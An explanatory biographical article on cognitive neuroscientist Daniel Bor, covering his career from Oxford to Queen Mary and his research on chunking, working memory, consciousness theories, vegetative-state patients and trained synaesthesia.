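# Daniel Bor: career and research in the neuroscience of consciousness

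## Education, research posts and the path to consciousness science

Daniel Bor is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how the brain gives rise to thinking, memory and perception. He has been a Senior Lecturer (equivalent to associate professor) in Psychology at Queen Mary University of London since 2021, according to his staff profile there, *Dr Daniel Bor*. He also holds a visiting post at the University of Cambridge, where he earned his doctorate. General readers know him for *The Ravenous Brain* (2012), a popular book about what consciousness is for. His scientific papers, published from 2000 to 2026, also cover intelligence, memory, autism, brain damage and, more recently, dementia.

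Much of this work bears on consciousness, which means having any subjective experience, such as seeing a colour or feeling pain. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who helped make it a laboratory subject, recalls in the Allen Institute's *Exploring the Mind’s Mysteries with Christof Koch* that he and Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, drew up a practical programme for studying it with brain scans and recordings. Researchers in this tradition look for neural correlates of consciousness, which are patterns of brain activity that reliably accompany a conscious experience. Finding one does not show what produces the experience, because activity that accompanies seeing a face may come from paying attention to it or preparing to report it. The field now has its own conferences and institutes, but Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, still call the biophysical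 basis of consciousness "a substantial challenge".

Bor came to consciousness science through memory research. Much of his early work used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to study working memory, the small store of information a person can hold and manipulate in mind for a few seconds. Those experiments drew his attention to the prefrontal parietal network, linked regions at the front and upper back of the brain that are active in attention, working memory and other demanding tasks. He groups the two regions under one name because he thinks they play similar roles in consciousness, according to a review of *The Ravenous Brain* in the New York Journal of Books.

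### From physics to the brain

Most of what Bor has said about his motives dates from 2012, when his book *The Ravenous Brain* came out. *Times Higher Education* ran a short profile of him that year alongside Tristan Bekinschtein's review of the book. In the profile, Bor recalled saving up questions from the age of six or seven for relatives who were physicists. He wanted to know how anyone could tell that light does not travel infinitely fast, and when the Sun would die. The answers gave him more questions. By his late teens, physics had come to seem "a little dry and impersonal", and he decided that psychology would let him ask equally basic questions, such as what consciousness is.

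Bor studied psychology and philosophy at Balliol College, Oxford, and graduated in 1997, according to his author page at Capeia, a science website. He liked philosophy's logic and intellectual games, but some of it struck him as vague on closer inspection. In *Why Solving Puzzles Is Fun*, a Time interview about the book, he added that philosophy had seemed to be making little progress and to be out of touch with fast-moving neuroscience. He has also written about his father's stroke, which happened during his final exams. It showed him how much a small brain injury can change a person and tipped him towards neuroscience.

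When the interviewer asked whether he had concluded that consciousness depends specifically on the brain, Bor replied that this was "just too obvious", though he allowed that philosophers might think he was missing something subtle. Brain damage alters experience, which is good evidence that experience depends on the brain. But this does not explain why any brain activity should come with experience at all, which is what philosophers argue about. According to Bekinschtein, Bor holds in the book that most philosophical arguments on the subject rely on intuition, so they are good starting points for experiments but should not be treated as conclusions.

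### Cambridge, 1998 to 2010

In 1998 Bor moved to Cambridge for a doctorate at the Medical Research Council's publicly funded Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. He belonged to St John's College and received the degree in 2002. His supervisors were John Duncan and Adrian Owen, whose interests shaped much of what he did next.

Duncan studies intelligence and what the frontal lobes contribute to it. *Science* published Duncan's "A neural basis for general intelligence" in 2000, while Bor, one of its eight authors, was still a student. Duncan and Bor's joint papers continue to 2013. Owen works on memory and on finding signs of awareness in patients who cannot respond. He and Bor worked on a 2002 paper about the vegetative state, in which patients are awake but show no sign of awareness. They continued to work together for more than a decade after Bor left the unit, and the publication list on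 Queen Mary University of London's research page includes their joint work on Alzheimer's disease between 2011 and 2023.

Bor's doctorate led to four papers, including one in *Science* and one in *Neuron*, according to the Daphne Jackson Trust, a charity that later gave him a fellowship. He stayed on at the unit as a research fellow until early 2010. Bekinschtein, then a visiting doctoral student from Buenos Aires, remembers him as rather shy, and remembers his remarks at talks as short and to the point. Bor was developing his ideas about attention, working memory and chunking, which means combining several items into one meaningful unit so that they take up less working memory.

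In 2007 and 2008 he also published with Simon Baron-Cohen, a Cambridge psychologist who studies autism. The joint papers listed in the University of Cambridge's *Dr Daniel Bor* and in Queen Mary's records include an fMRI study of how "systemizing", the drive to analyse things in terms of rules, affects attention. Another is about a man with an exceptional memory for digits who had both Asperger syndrome, a form of autism, and synaesthesia, in which one kind of input, such as a letter, regularly triggers another experience, such as a colour. Bor continued to study synaesthesia for the next fifteen years.

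### Sussex, and a way back into research

In early 2010, Bor moved to the Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science at the University of Sussex, now the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science. He told *Times Higher Education* that few other places in the world were dedicated to the field, and that he found the centre's mixture of mathematical modelling, psychology, brain imaging and clinical work the most exciting way to study consciousness. The move was risky for someone with his record. Bekinschtein, who calls consciousness "the dark side of the neuroscience force", remarks that most senior scholars would not advise a young scientist from "proper" cognitive neuroscience to take it up.

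Anil Seth, then the centre's co-director, became Bor's most regular collaborator there. Seth works on the biological basis of conscious experience and is now the centre's director and Professor of Cognitive and Computational Neuroscience, according to the European Research Council's *Anil Seth*. He and Bor published a review article on the prefrontal parietal network in 2012, and later trained adults to have synaesthetic experiences and used magnetic brain stimulation to test visual awareness. Adam Barrett, a Sussex researcher who works on mathematical measures of information in the brain, joined them as a co-author in 2014. The three still write together, most recently with Milinkovic and other colleagues. Their paper, *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), assesses Giulio Tononi's theory that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of integrated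 cause-effect structure in a physical system.

Bor's staff profile lists posts at the Cambridge unit, then Sussex, then Cambridge again, with no gap between them. According to the Daphne Jackson Trust, however, he took a career break, during which he wrote a popular science book to keep up with the literature, and two years later accepted a three-year, part-time contract at Sussex. The Trust does not date the break, and two years are hard to fit between a Cambridge fellowship that ended in early 2010 and a Sussex post that began then. He may have had a place at the centre before the contract started.

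When the contract ended, he applied widely for lectureships but never made a shortlist, he told the Trust. He heard unofficially that appointment panels cared almost only about the last few years of publications, and that the break had counted against him. He was also ineligible for most grants because too many years had passed since his doctorate. He returned to research through a fellowship from the Trust, which supports people coming back after at least two years away for family, caring or health reasons. It has helped more than 500 people return, according to the Daphne Jackson Trust's *Impact Report 2026* (2026). The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public funder, sponsored Bor's fellowship, a part-time post in Cambridge's psychology department supervised by Bekinschtein, the reviewer from 2012. There he studied how alertness affects thinking and remembering,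 and how this changes with age.

Bor then received a fellowship from Wellcome, the medical research charity. According to his profile, he returned to Cambridge with it in 2017, but Wellcome's *The neural markers of cognitive reserve* gives 2018 as the year of the award. The profile does not mention the Daphne Jackson fellowship, so 2017 may just be the year he returned.

The Wellcome project concerned cognitive reserve, the capacity to keep thinking well despite ageing or brain damage. Some people with Alzheimer's disease perform well on mental tests despite considerable damage to their brains, and whatever protects them might point to a treatment. Bor proposed to search large sets of existing brain scans for healthy people who still performed well when drowsy, and to look for what was distinctive in the structure of their brains. He would then check whether the same structures support mental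 resilience in Alzheimer's disease, and run a new scanning study to test whether a drug could improve that resilience. The check was needed because staying sharp while sleepy and staying sharp with damaged tissue might depend on different parts of the brain, in which case the findings from healthy people would not apply to patients.

### Queen Mary University of London

Bor took his Wellcome funding with him when he moved to Queen Mary in 2021. The university lists a transferred grant of £220,316 for a "research career re-entry fellowship", which ran from October 2021 to June 2024.

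His lab now works on dementia and consciousness. It studies how some brains resist the effects of ageing and dementia, and whether new ways of scanning could catch dementia earlier. It also looks for markers of consciousness and cognition in brain recordings. The lab tends to use the same tools for both topics, drawn from information theory, the mathematics of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. One of his doctoral students, Keenan Down, applies these tools to diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and predicting its course. Another, Maxime Janbon, studies neural activity during sensing and learning.

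Bor's closest collaborators on the mathematics are Pedro Mediano, of the Department of Computing at Imperial College London, and Fernando Rosas, who holds posts at Sussex, Imperial and Oxford. Both develop measures of how the parts of a complex system, such as a brain, carry information separately and together. Their joint papers with Bor begin in April 2020, before he left Cambridge, and continue through 2026. Some of the papers are about subjects other than brains. In *Synch.Live*, published in April 2026, they and several colleagues studied people who solved a problem as a group by moving like a flock, and who felt more connected to others.

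The newest grant, worth £429,712, comes from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR). It runs from June 2026 to June 2029 and funds a project titled "Decoding Brain Information: Next-Gen Imaging Tools for Mental Health and Dementia Research". Dementia has been Bor's main clinical subject for years. Mental health is less prominent in his recent papers, though he gave it a chapter in *The Ravenous Brain*.

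Queen Mary still lists him in the post he took in 2021. His April 2026 paper with Barrett and colleagues gives its Department of Psychology as his affiliation, and the NIHR grant started there two months later. Cambridge lists him as a Visiting Scientist, and he leads research in its Consciousness and Cognition Lab. Hachette Book Group's and Perseus Books' pages on him are out of date, describing him as a research fellow at the Sackler Centre in Sussex. Queen Mary's research page also still calls him a Wellcome Trust Fellow, more than two years after the grant's end date.

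### Writing and talks

Bor has written about neuroscience for *New Scientist*, *Scientific American Mind*, *Slate* and *Wired UK*, among others. He has spoken at the Royal Institution and the Science Museum in London, at *New Scientist*'s "Instant Expert" events, and in the distinguished speaker series of the Mind Science Foundation in Texas. He has been a guest on many radio programmes, and in 2012 he discussed his book on the podcast Little Atoms.

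Bor was one of several Sussex contributors to *30-Second Brain*, edited by Seth and first published in March 2014. The book explains fifty ideas in neuroscience, each in two pages at most, with 300 words and a picture, according to Icon Books' *30-Second Brain*. Bor wrote about the specialisation of the brain, or how scientists know that different areas do different jobs, such as memory. Seth and another Sussex colleague, Ryota Kanai, wrote about consciousness, according to the University of Sussex's *Quick thinking*.

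In his book *The Ravenous Brain*, Bor sets out his theory that consciousness serves to find patterns and gather knowledge. He draws on the working-memory experiments he had run in Cambridge.

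## Chunking and the theory of The Ravenous Brain

Many of those experiments were about chunking. *Resolving the Electroencephalographic Correlates of Rapid Goal-Directed Chunking in the Frontal-Parietal Network* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the letters F-B-I-I-B-M. Someone who sees them as unrelated has to hold six items in working memory, but someone who spots FBI and IBM has to hold only two and can spell out all six letters from them later. Estimates of working memory capacity are often about four items, so six separate letters are too many but two names fit easily.

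Rehearsal, or repeating the letters under one's breath, stops them fading but still leaves six to remember. A larger memory would help with any string of letters, whereas chunking only helps when there is a pattern to find. Most people find ABC CIA IRS TSA easy to remember and CSB ICR AAI CTA hard, although the letters are almost the same. Both strings come from Scientific American's *MIND Reviews*, which covered Bor's book.

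Chunking loses no information in the FBI example, but it can also be approximate. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, built a computer model that had to remember several colours and could store two similar blues as one in-between blue. This left room for other colours but made the model's memory of the blues less precise. The model did better than versions that could not merge colours, even when those versions had room for every colour. Having more places to store colours made it harder to learn where to put each one and where to find it again.

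Bor's theory is mainly about actively searching for patterns. A fluent reader recognises "dog" as a word without looking for it. Bartlett, Boggan and Krawczyk (2013) write in *Expertise and processing distorted structure in chess* that, on Bor's account, such automatic recognition makes little demand on the prefrontal parietal network.

### Scanning people as they find patterns

In 2003 Bor published an fMRI study of chunking in *Neuron* with Duncan, Owen and another colleague. Participants memorised paths of positions on a four-by-four grid. Some paths formed something recognisable, such as a letter, and others had no obvious structure. The structured paths were easier to remember, but the prefrontal cortex was more active while people memorised them. Pang and colleagues' summary of this work notes that the inferior parietal lobule, towards the upper back of the brain, was also more active.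 Later, while people were keeping the path in mind, unstructured paths produced more activity in parietal and premotor areas.

This was surprising because prefrontal activity usually rises as a task gets harder. If it tracked only how much people were holding in memory, the unstructured paths should have produced more of it. But better recall does not mean people did less work at every stage. Noticing that a path looks like a letter takes thought, and people would do this while memorising, when the extra activity appeared. The study therefore separates chunking from memory load, but not from mental effort in general.

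Bor and Owen followed this with a study of number sequences, published online in 2006 and in print in 2007. Bor gives examples in *That last Sudoku number* (2018), a first-person essay on his theory published by Capeia. People could chunk 21 32 43 54, which goes up by 11 each time, whereas 38 91 27 58 has little structure. Participants had also studied some sequences beforehand and could chunk these by recognising them. For comparison, they did a long-term memory task and mental arithmetic.

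Both kinds of chunking activated the prefrontal parietal network more than the other tasks did, and mathematical chunking activated it most, even though the other tasks were at least as hard, judging by accuracy. Bor and Seth later made this result central to their theory in *Consciousness and the prefrontal parietal network* (2012). The result shows that neither arithmetic nor memory retrieval alone accounts for the activity. However, someone chunking 21 32 43 54 has to do sums and remember numbers at the same time, so some of the extra activity may come from combining the two.

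Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on chess players. They scanned 11 masters and 11 weaker players as they watched a series of chessboards and pressed buttons whenever one repeated. Some boards came from normal games and others had their pieces placed at random. Masters recognise familiar positions automatically, so the researchers expected random boards to make them search for chunks and activate the network more. Parts of the masters' left frontal and parietal cortex were more active for random boards. But the masters' accuracy also fell from 98% to 89% on these boards, and nine of the 11 rated them as more difficult. The extra activity could therefore reflect ordinary effort, whereas in Bor's experiments it was interesting because it came with the easier sequences.

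Pang's group used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, to time activity across the network. Eighteen students combined pieces of Chinese characters, either familiar components or single strokes. They were right 99% of the time with components, compared with 84% for strokes, and took less than half as long. The extra activity for components began over the back of the head about 350 milliseconds after the second piece appeared, and over the front at about 400 milliseconds. Pang and colleagues suggest that posterior areas put the chunk together and frontal areas then evaluate the result. If so, the prefrontal activity in Bor's studies might partly reflect people checking a pattern they had already found. However, the two periods overlap, and EEG locates activity only roughly.

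### A record-breaking memory and a training trial

Bor and Baron-Cohen studied Daniel Tammet, a man with an exceptional memory for digits. Bor recalls in Capeia's *The Sound of Tuesday* (2019) that Tammet had just set a European record by reciting 22,514 digits of pi, and said he could learn a language in a week. A television documentary in Iceland tested this, and he succeeded.

Bor scanned Tammet and a comparison group as they memorised structured and unstructured digits. The comparison group did better on the structured sequences and had more lateral prefrontal activity for them, as in the earlier work. Tammet's lateral prefrontal cortex was more active than theirs as he memorised digits, but equally active for both kinds of sequence. He may have been chunking everything, perhaps with the help of his synaesthesia, so that Bor's built-in structure made no difference. Or he may have ignored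 that structure and used another method. The scans do not distinguish between these explanations, and the findings may not apply to other people with exceptional memories.

Chunking can also be taught. In a randomised trial published in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2017, Jonathan Huntley, Bor, Owen and colleagues gave 30 people with mild Alzheimer's disease 18 half-hour sessions over about eight weeks. One group practised chunking on tasks that adapted to their performance, and the other did a comparison activity. The chunking group improved in verbal working memory and in general cognitive tests that they had not practised. Their lateral prefrontal and parietal activity during the memory task also fell relative to the comparison group, which fits the idea that practice makes chunking less demanding. The result is promising for such a cheap treatment, but the trial was small and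 has no direct bearing on what consciousness is for.

### From chunking to consciousness

Bor and Seth's 2012 paper connects the chunking experiments to consciousness. Tsuchiya and Van Boxtel (2013), in *Attention and consciousness in different senses*, published it alongside several papers that disagreed with it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The prefrontal parietal network becomes more active when people become aware of something, and parts of it become less active when they lose consciousness.
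2. People use the same network for attention and working memory, so these are probably core parts of consciousness.
3. Chunking activates this network especially strongly, even compared with other demanding tasks.
4. So a main purpose of consciousness may be to find useful patterns in new information, and through them new solutions to problems.

The paper presents the conclusion as a suggestion. Bor is more confident in his 2018 essay for Capeia, where he calls the central evolutionary purpose of consciousness "a kind of ideas factory".

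He and Seth also describe how this could work in an animal that relies mostly on automatic routines. When a routine fails, often because the situation is new or complicated, the relevant information enters consciousness. Attention selects what matters, and working memory brings together information from different sources. Chunking then compresses it and may reveal a rule that the animal can use. With practice the solution becomes automatic too, which leaves consciousness free for the next problem. The process uses a lot of energy, but Bor and Seth think that more efficient routines and better ways of finding rewards and avoiding threats make up for this.

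Bor illustrates the last stage with an experiment on golfers. Novices putted better when they concentrated on their swing, but professionals did better when they had to listen for beeps instead, presumably because thinking about a skill they had automated disrupted it.

### Does awareness depend on the front of the brain?

Some of the evidence that the network accompanies awareness comes from ambiguous pictures, such as one that people see as either a vase or two faces. The network becomes more active when their experience switches between the two, although the picture stays the same. In another study that Bor and Seth cite, volunteers' lateral prefrontal activity fell as an anaesthetic made them less conscious. Bor and Seth also cite impairments after brain damage and after transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses magnetic pulses to briefly alter activity in a chosen part of the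 brain. However, Bor and colleagues later failed to find that TMS impaired visual awareness.

The ambiguous pictures pose a problem because people usually press a button to report each flip. They have to notice the change, decide what they are seeing and respond, and any of these could activate the network. Catherine Tallon-Baudry raised this objection in the same collection as Bor and Seth's paper. She also pointed out that some experiments on awareness had found no extra activity in the network, and that many had not varied attention and awareness independently, as Tsuchiya and Van Boxtel note in their introduction.

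Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back...?*, took the objection further and argued that these correlates are in the back of the brain. In one study they cite, when people did not have to report what they saw, differences in activity remained in occipital and parietal areas but not in frontal ones. When researchers woke sleepers and asked whether they had been dreaming, the difference in activity between dreaming and dreamless sleep was also mainly towards the back.

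Their evidence from brain damage is harder to attribute to reporting. Surgeons removed most of both frontal lobes from one man, known as Patient A. He later toured a neurological institute with a group that included two distinguished neurologists, and for more than an hour nobody noticed anything unusual. Among patients still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury, 98% had damage to the fibres that connect the two hemispheres towards the back. Frontal injuries did not predict who would recover. Seeming normal on a tour is not a sensitive test of experience, and the surgeons left some frontal cortex. But it is hard to see how the whole network could be necessary for consciousness if someone can lose most of its frontal half and still walk around and talk to people.

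Boly and colleagues count the parietal lobe as part of the back of the cortex, so even if they are right, their view excludes only the prefrontal half of Bor's network. Their strongest evidence is against that half, which the 2003 chunking study emphasised. Two of them, Tononi and Koch, are prominent supporters of integrated information theory (IIT), which favours the back of the cortex.

Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied in the same issue that a few null findings should not falsify prefrontal theories. This is reasonable, particularly for scans, because fMRI can miss activity that is sparse or varies from person to person. Recordings also suggest that not all prefrontal activity relates to the task. Kapoor, Besserve and colleagues (2018), in *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content*, found that the region processes what is consciously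 seen separately from the stage of the task.

In 2025 *Nature* published the Cogitate Consortium's direct test of two rival theories, IIT and global workspace theory. Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available, through what Dehaene and Changeux (2011) call the "ignition" of a large network of prefrontal and parietal areas. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance. The consortium then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols.

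The results contradicted some predictions of both theories. The researchers could tell what kind of image people were seeing from activity in visual areas and part of the frontal cortex, but the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some other features of the images. It also mostly lacked the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as IIT predicted, but the sustained synchronisation it predicted between posterior areas was missing. Defenders of workspace theory can argue that participants had no reason to notice when an image disappeared.

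These results suggest that the front of the brain has some but not all of the information about what people see, which is consistent with a network like Bor's. But the images were easy to see and participants had no patterns to work out, so the experiment did not test his idea about chunking.

### Attention, working memory and the step to purpose

There is good evidence that attention affects what people notice. In a well-known experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to spot a person in a gorilla suit. Bor and Seth also cite an experiment in which 88% of people did not immediately notice a natural scene while tracking several moving objects, compared with 4% when looking for scenes was their only task. However, more of them could say what kind of scene it was when asked afterwards. Some may have seen it dimly or forgotten it quickly, so 88% may overstate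 how many were unaware of it.

Bor and Seth accept that attention is not enough for awareness, because people can attend to the location of a hidden shape and respond to the shape without ever seeing it. A study of afterimages, the patterns people see after staring at something, is harder for them to explain. Afterimages lasted longer when people could see the original pattern, but faded sooner when people paid attention to it. If attention and awareness have opposite effects, they are presumably different processes. Bor and Seth reply that attention may have suppressed a distracting afterimage so that people could see more useful things. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it needs its own test.

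Even if attention and working memory are closely tied to awareness, inferring what awareness is for from that link is the weakest part of the argument. Brain regions are large and do many things, so two largely unrelated processes can activate the same region. Kapoor's result is an example within the prefrontal cortex. Chunking might activate the network most strongly because it demands a lot of working memory, while awareness depends on something else in the same region or on a different region.

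Bor and Seth also argue, without relying on shared brain regions, that people seem to need consciousness for most logic, non-trivial mathematics and learning almost any new sequence. They discuss a well-known claim to the contrary, that people choose better between complicated options, such as cars with 12 features each, when they do not think about them consciously. Later attempts to replicate this found no effect or found that conscious thought was better. Other studies show fairly sophisticated unconscious processing, such as reacting to a mismatched scene before becoming aware of it, but none that Bor and Seth discuss involves working out a new series.

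This is better evidence for the theory than the scans are, but it leaves open whether consciousness finds patterns or only accompanies the brain processes that do. Soni and Frank's model learned from rewards alone when to chunk, and they note that people's memory strategies may be unconscious. Bor could answer that merging two shades of blue is much simpler than discovering a rule.

### The book's other claims and its reception

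Chunking is only one of the subjects of *The Ravenous Brain*. According to Kirkus Reviews, Bor dismisses many philosophical debates in the opening chapter, then discusses the evolution of consciousness, anaesthesia, awareness in animals and in people with brain injuries, and mental illness.

Bor's distrust of philosophical intuition is clearest when he discusses the privacy of experience. Most people find it obvious that nobody else can have their experiences, but Bor thinks this is just because human brains are not connected. In his 2018 essay he cites Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins who are joined at the head and share part of a brain structure called the thalamus. When one eats ketchup, the other, who dislikes it, tries to scrape it off her own tongue. The case shows that sensory signals can pass between two people. A philosopher could still say that each twin has her own experience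 of the taste, however similar the two experiences are.

Bor describes schizophrenia, autism and attention-deficit disorder as disorders of consciousness. In schizophrenia, as Bekinschtein explains the idea, people have trouble controlling attention and working memory, and cannot tell real patterns from imaginary ones. Bor sees autism as an excess of awareness, with the symptoms as ways of coping with it. But differences in attention and memory do not by themselves show that consciousness is disordered. Bor also thinks that disrupted sleep is likely to be a cause of some of these conditions rather than a symptom, according to the University of Sussex's *Sussex neuroscientist explains why we’re hungry for puzzles* (2012). This idea is easier to test, because if it is right, treating people's sleep problems should improve their other symptoms.

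The book ends with advice to meditate and put chunks aside for a while, because the world is more beautiful without them. This fits a little oddly with the rest of the book, since someone who stops looking for patterns and enjoys the view is still conscious, perhaps vividly so. Bor can say that consciousness has a purpose it does not always serve, but then chunking does not explain what makes an experience conscious.

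Reviews were mostly positive. Kirkus called the book enthusiastic and praised its anecdotes and thought experiments. Bekinschtein also liked it, though he struggled with parts of the second chapter and was unconvinced by Bor's talk of "ideas" in DNA and RNA. His review is not independent, because he said he already knew and liked Bor, and the two later published together.

The reviewer for Scientific American was less enthusiastic, and thought that Bor had packed in perhaps too much, that much of his "controversial" theory was common sense, and that it could not be tested. Bekinschtein hoped that laboratories would test it. Parts of the theory are testable, as the chess study shows, and its claim about the purpose of consciousness could be too. If people could reliably work out a new and complicated rule from information they never became aware of, it would be hard to maintain that consciousness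 is for working out such rules.

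## Experiments on awareness: patients, brain stimulation and trained synaesthesia

Researchers can use experiments on consciousness to study whether someone is conscious at all, what they are experiencing, or how well they judge their own perceptions. The answer to one question may not settle the others. A patient who cannot move may be fully conscious, and someone who sees a shape correctly may think they were guessing. Bor has worked on all three questions, usually as part of a larger team.

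### Looking for awareness in unresponsive patients

Doctors often judge whether a brain-injured patient is conscious by asking them to do something, such as squeeze a hand. This fails if the patient is aware but cannot move. As a doctoral student, Bor began working on this problem with Owen, and their 2002 paper was about finding remaining mental function in patients in a persistent vegetative state. But a brain can respond to a voice or a face without the person being aware of it, as when a sleeper's brain responds to sounds.

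Asking patients to imagine something avoids much of this difficulty. *When thoughts become action* (Boly, Coleman and colleagues, 2007), which Bor and Owen co-wrote, compared four imagery tasks in healthy people to find out which ones fMRI could detect reliably. *Looking for hidden signs of consciousness* (Bownds, 2007), a blog post from the same month, reports 24 volunteers, apparently for this study. Imagining a game of tennis and imagining a walk around one's house activated separate networks, so researchers could tell the two apart on a scan.

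Owen had already tried both tasks on a patient, in a 2006 paper that Bor did not work on. The patient, a 23-year-old woman, was still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. According to *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review, her brain activity during each task resembled that of healthy volunteers.

*Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness*, which used the same tasks on 22 patients, describes the procedure. The patient hears "tennis" and imagines hitting a ball back and forth for 30 seconds, then hears "relax" and rests for 30 seconds. This happens five times, and the navigation task follows the same pattern. The word "tennis" might trigger some brain activity automatically, but that would probably fade well before the 30 seconds were up. To keep imagining until the next cue, a patient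 has to understand the instruction, remember it and choose to follow it, and it is hard to see how someone could do this while unconscious.

The absence of a response is much weaker evidence, because the patient may be deaf, asleep, unable to understand speech or bad at imagining tennis. Even a clear response reveals little about what the patient is feeling. A few patients have used imagery to answer yes-or-no questions, and *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI* describes how researchers checked the method by asking patients about their own lives, since their families could confirm the answers. But most patients who can follow commands in the scanner cannot communicate this way, as Osborne, Owen and Fernández-Espejo (2015) note in *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness*.

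Imagery tasks are poorly suited to severe Alzheimer's disease because a patient may be conscious but unable to hold an instruction in mind for 30 seconds. Bor has worked on awareness in Alzheimer's with Huntley, who led the chunking trial. Queen Mary University of London lists among its publications a 2021 paper on understanding the disease as a disorder of consciousness and a 2023 paper on assessing awareness in its severe stage. A 2024 paper is about whether arousal and consciousness are reduced in mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes precedes dementia.

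Measures of the complexity of brain activity could help assess consciousness in people with Alzheimer's, since they do not require patients to follow instructions. They would have to distinguish a loss of consciousness from the disease's other effects. Someone who forgets a conversation within minutes was presumably conscious during it, and someone who does not realise that they are ill may still feel pain.

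### Training adults to see coloured letters

At Sussex, Bor and Nicolas Rothen led an attempt to change what people experience by training 14 adults without synaesthesia to associate 13 letters with particular colours. The training lasted nine weeks, and they published the results in 2014. *Coordinated neural, behavioral, and phenomenological changes in perceptual plasticity through overtraining of synesthetic associations* (Rothen, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2018) describes about an hour of training a day, five days a week, which comes to about 45 hours. But the team's own review, *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* (Schwartzman, Bor and colleagues, 2019), gives a total of less than 24 hours.

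In one task, participants saw a letter and had to touch the matching colour as fast as they could. Most of the tasks became harder as people improved. Earlier studies had mostly trained people for a few minutes a day for up to four weeks, and had often mixed in wrong colours. This training made the associations automatic, but in most of the studies it did not lead people to report seeing colours.

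After training, Bor's participants passed the standard test for synaesthesia on the 13 trained letters but not on the other 13. The test asks people to choose a colour for each letter several times and measures how close the choices are. Participants were also slower to name the colour of a letter on the screen when that colour clashed with the one they had learned. So the associations were consistent and automatic, but someone who had simply memorised the colours very well might get the same results.

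The evidence that participants experienced colours comes from their own reports. Twelve of the 14 described something like synaesthesia. One reported glancing at the University of Sussex sign and seeing its letters in their trained colours. Another said that looking at a "p" was like having pink inside their head. According to a university press release, *Training can lead to synaesthetic experiences, study shows* (Bealing, 2014), some letters also acquired personalities, such as "x is boring" and "w is calm".

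Three months later, the participants had largely lost the colours. Rothen said at the time that the team did not claim to have turned anyone into a genuine synaesthete. The trained group's IQ scores had also risen by an average of 12 points compared with a group that did no training. Bor suggested that such training might eventually help children with attention deficits or people with early dementia, but he called the IQ result provisional. The comparison group had not spent nine weeks on demanding tasks, so the trained group may just have been more motivated or more used to being tested.

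The 2018 study had better comparison groups and shorter training, an hour a day for five weeks. One group learned colours for 13 letters, another learned abstract symbols for the same letters, and a third did the tests twice with no training in between. The researchers ran the groups one after another rather than assigning people at random.

| | Colours | Symbols | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
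| People in the final sample | 18 | 17 | 10 |
| Reported perceiving the colour or symbol | 18 | 3 | – |
| Association became more automatic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visual cortex became easier to stimulate | Yes (9 people) | No (17 people) | No (8 people) |
| Larger EEG response to checkerboards | Yes | No | No |

The researchers gave blindfolded participants TMS and found the weakest pulse that made them see flashes of light, which measures how easily the visual cortex can be stimulated. Natural synaesthetes tend to need weaker pulses than other people, and the colour group did too after training. The effect was about as large as the difference between natural synaesthetes and other people, though only nine members of the group had complete data.

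The symbol group provides the best evidence that the colours were more than strong associations, because its members' associations became just as automatic but few of them saw symbols. Suggestion is harder to rule out. Rothen and colleagues told participants that the training might improve their short-term memory and never mentioned synaesthesia. Afterwards, 15 of the 18 in the colour group said they had been unaware of the real aim. However, the interviewer asked them to describe "any associated color experience", which is a rather leading question. The symbol group got the same question about symbols, so the wording alone cannot explain the results, but it is probably easier to imagine an orange "o" than an unfamiliar symbol.

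Some of the reports do sound like imagery. One participant said that a tomato was "more of a real colour" than the trained green, which reminded them of a computer screen. This could be a memory of the training, which took place on a screen. But natural synaesthetes do not usually mistake their colours for real ones either. Schwartzman and colleagues found that everyone in the colour group could tell the learned colour from the letter's actual colour, whereas some highly suggestible people under hypnosis have reported that a suggested colour replaced the real one. Hypnosis can therefore produce vivid reports of colour without training, but the experiences may be different.

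The brain measurements do not settle whether training can induce synaesthesia. In *The Induction of Synaesthesia in Non-Synaesthetes*, Terhune, Luke and Cohen Kadosh (2017) had pointed out that no method of inducing synaesthesia had support from brain imaging. The 2018 results partly filled this gap, but they came from brain responses to magnetic pulses and checkerboards. They suggest that the visual system had become more excitable, but do not show that colour areas became active when people looked at black letters.

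In 2023 Bor and the same team published a further comparison and reported extensive overlap between trained and natural synaesthetic experiences. Whether the trained kind counts as synaesthesia depends partly on how long it has to last. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From multisensory integration to synaesthesia*, propose that trained associations should count if they are consistent, automatic, vivid and lasting, and interfere with other tasks. Otherwise they prefer the term "synaesthesia-like association", which fits the 2014 results because the colours faded. The training probably still changed what people experienced for a while, though it is unclear how far their colours went beyond vivid imagery.

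### Judging one's own perception

Metacognition is a person's ability to judge how good their own perceptions or decisions are. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how confident they are in each answer. Someone with good metacognition is more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, regardless of how often they are right.

In 2014 Bor, Seth, Barrett and two colleagues reported an effect they called "blind insight". Some people did no better than chance on a task, yet were more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes. This should not happen if people base their answers and their confidence on the same evidence, because evidence that is useless for answering can't help them tell which guesses are right. Confidence may therefore draw on information that does not affect the answer.

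Metacognition also offered a way to test whether the prefrontal parietal network, which Bor and Seth's theory links to awareness, contributes to awareness or is merely active at the same time. In 2010 Rounis, Lau and colleagues applied theta-burst TMS, a rapid series of pulses that can suppress activity for some minutes, to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of 20 people. They reported that the stimulation worsened metacognition but did not change accuracy. This was among the best evidence that the region plays a causal role in conscious perception.

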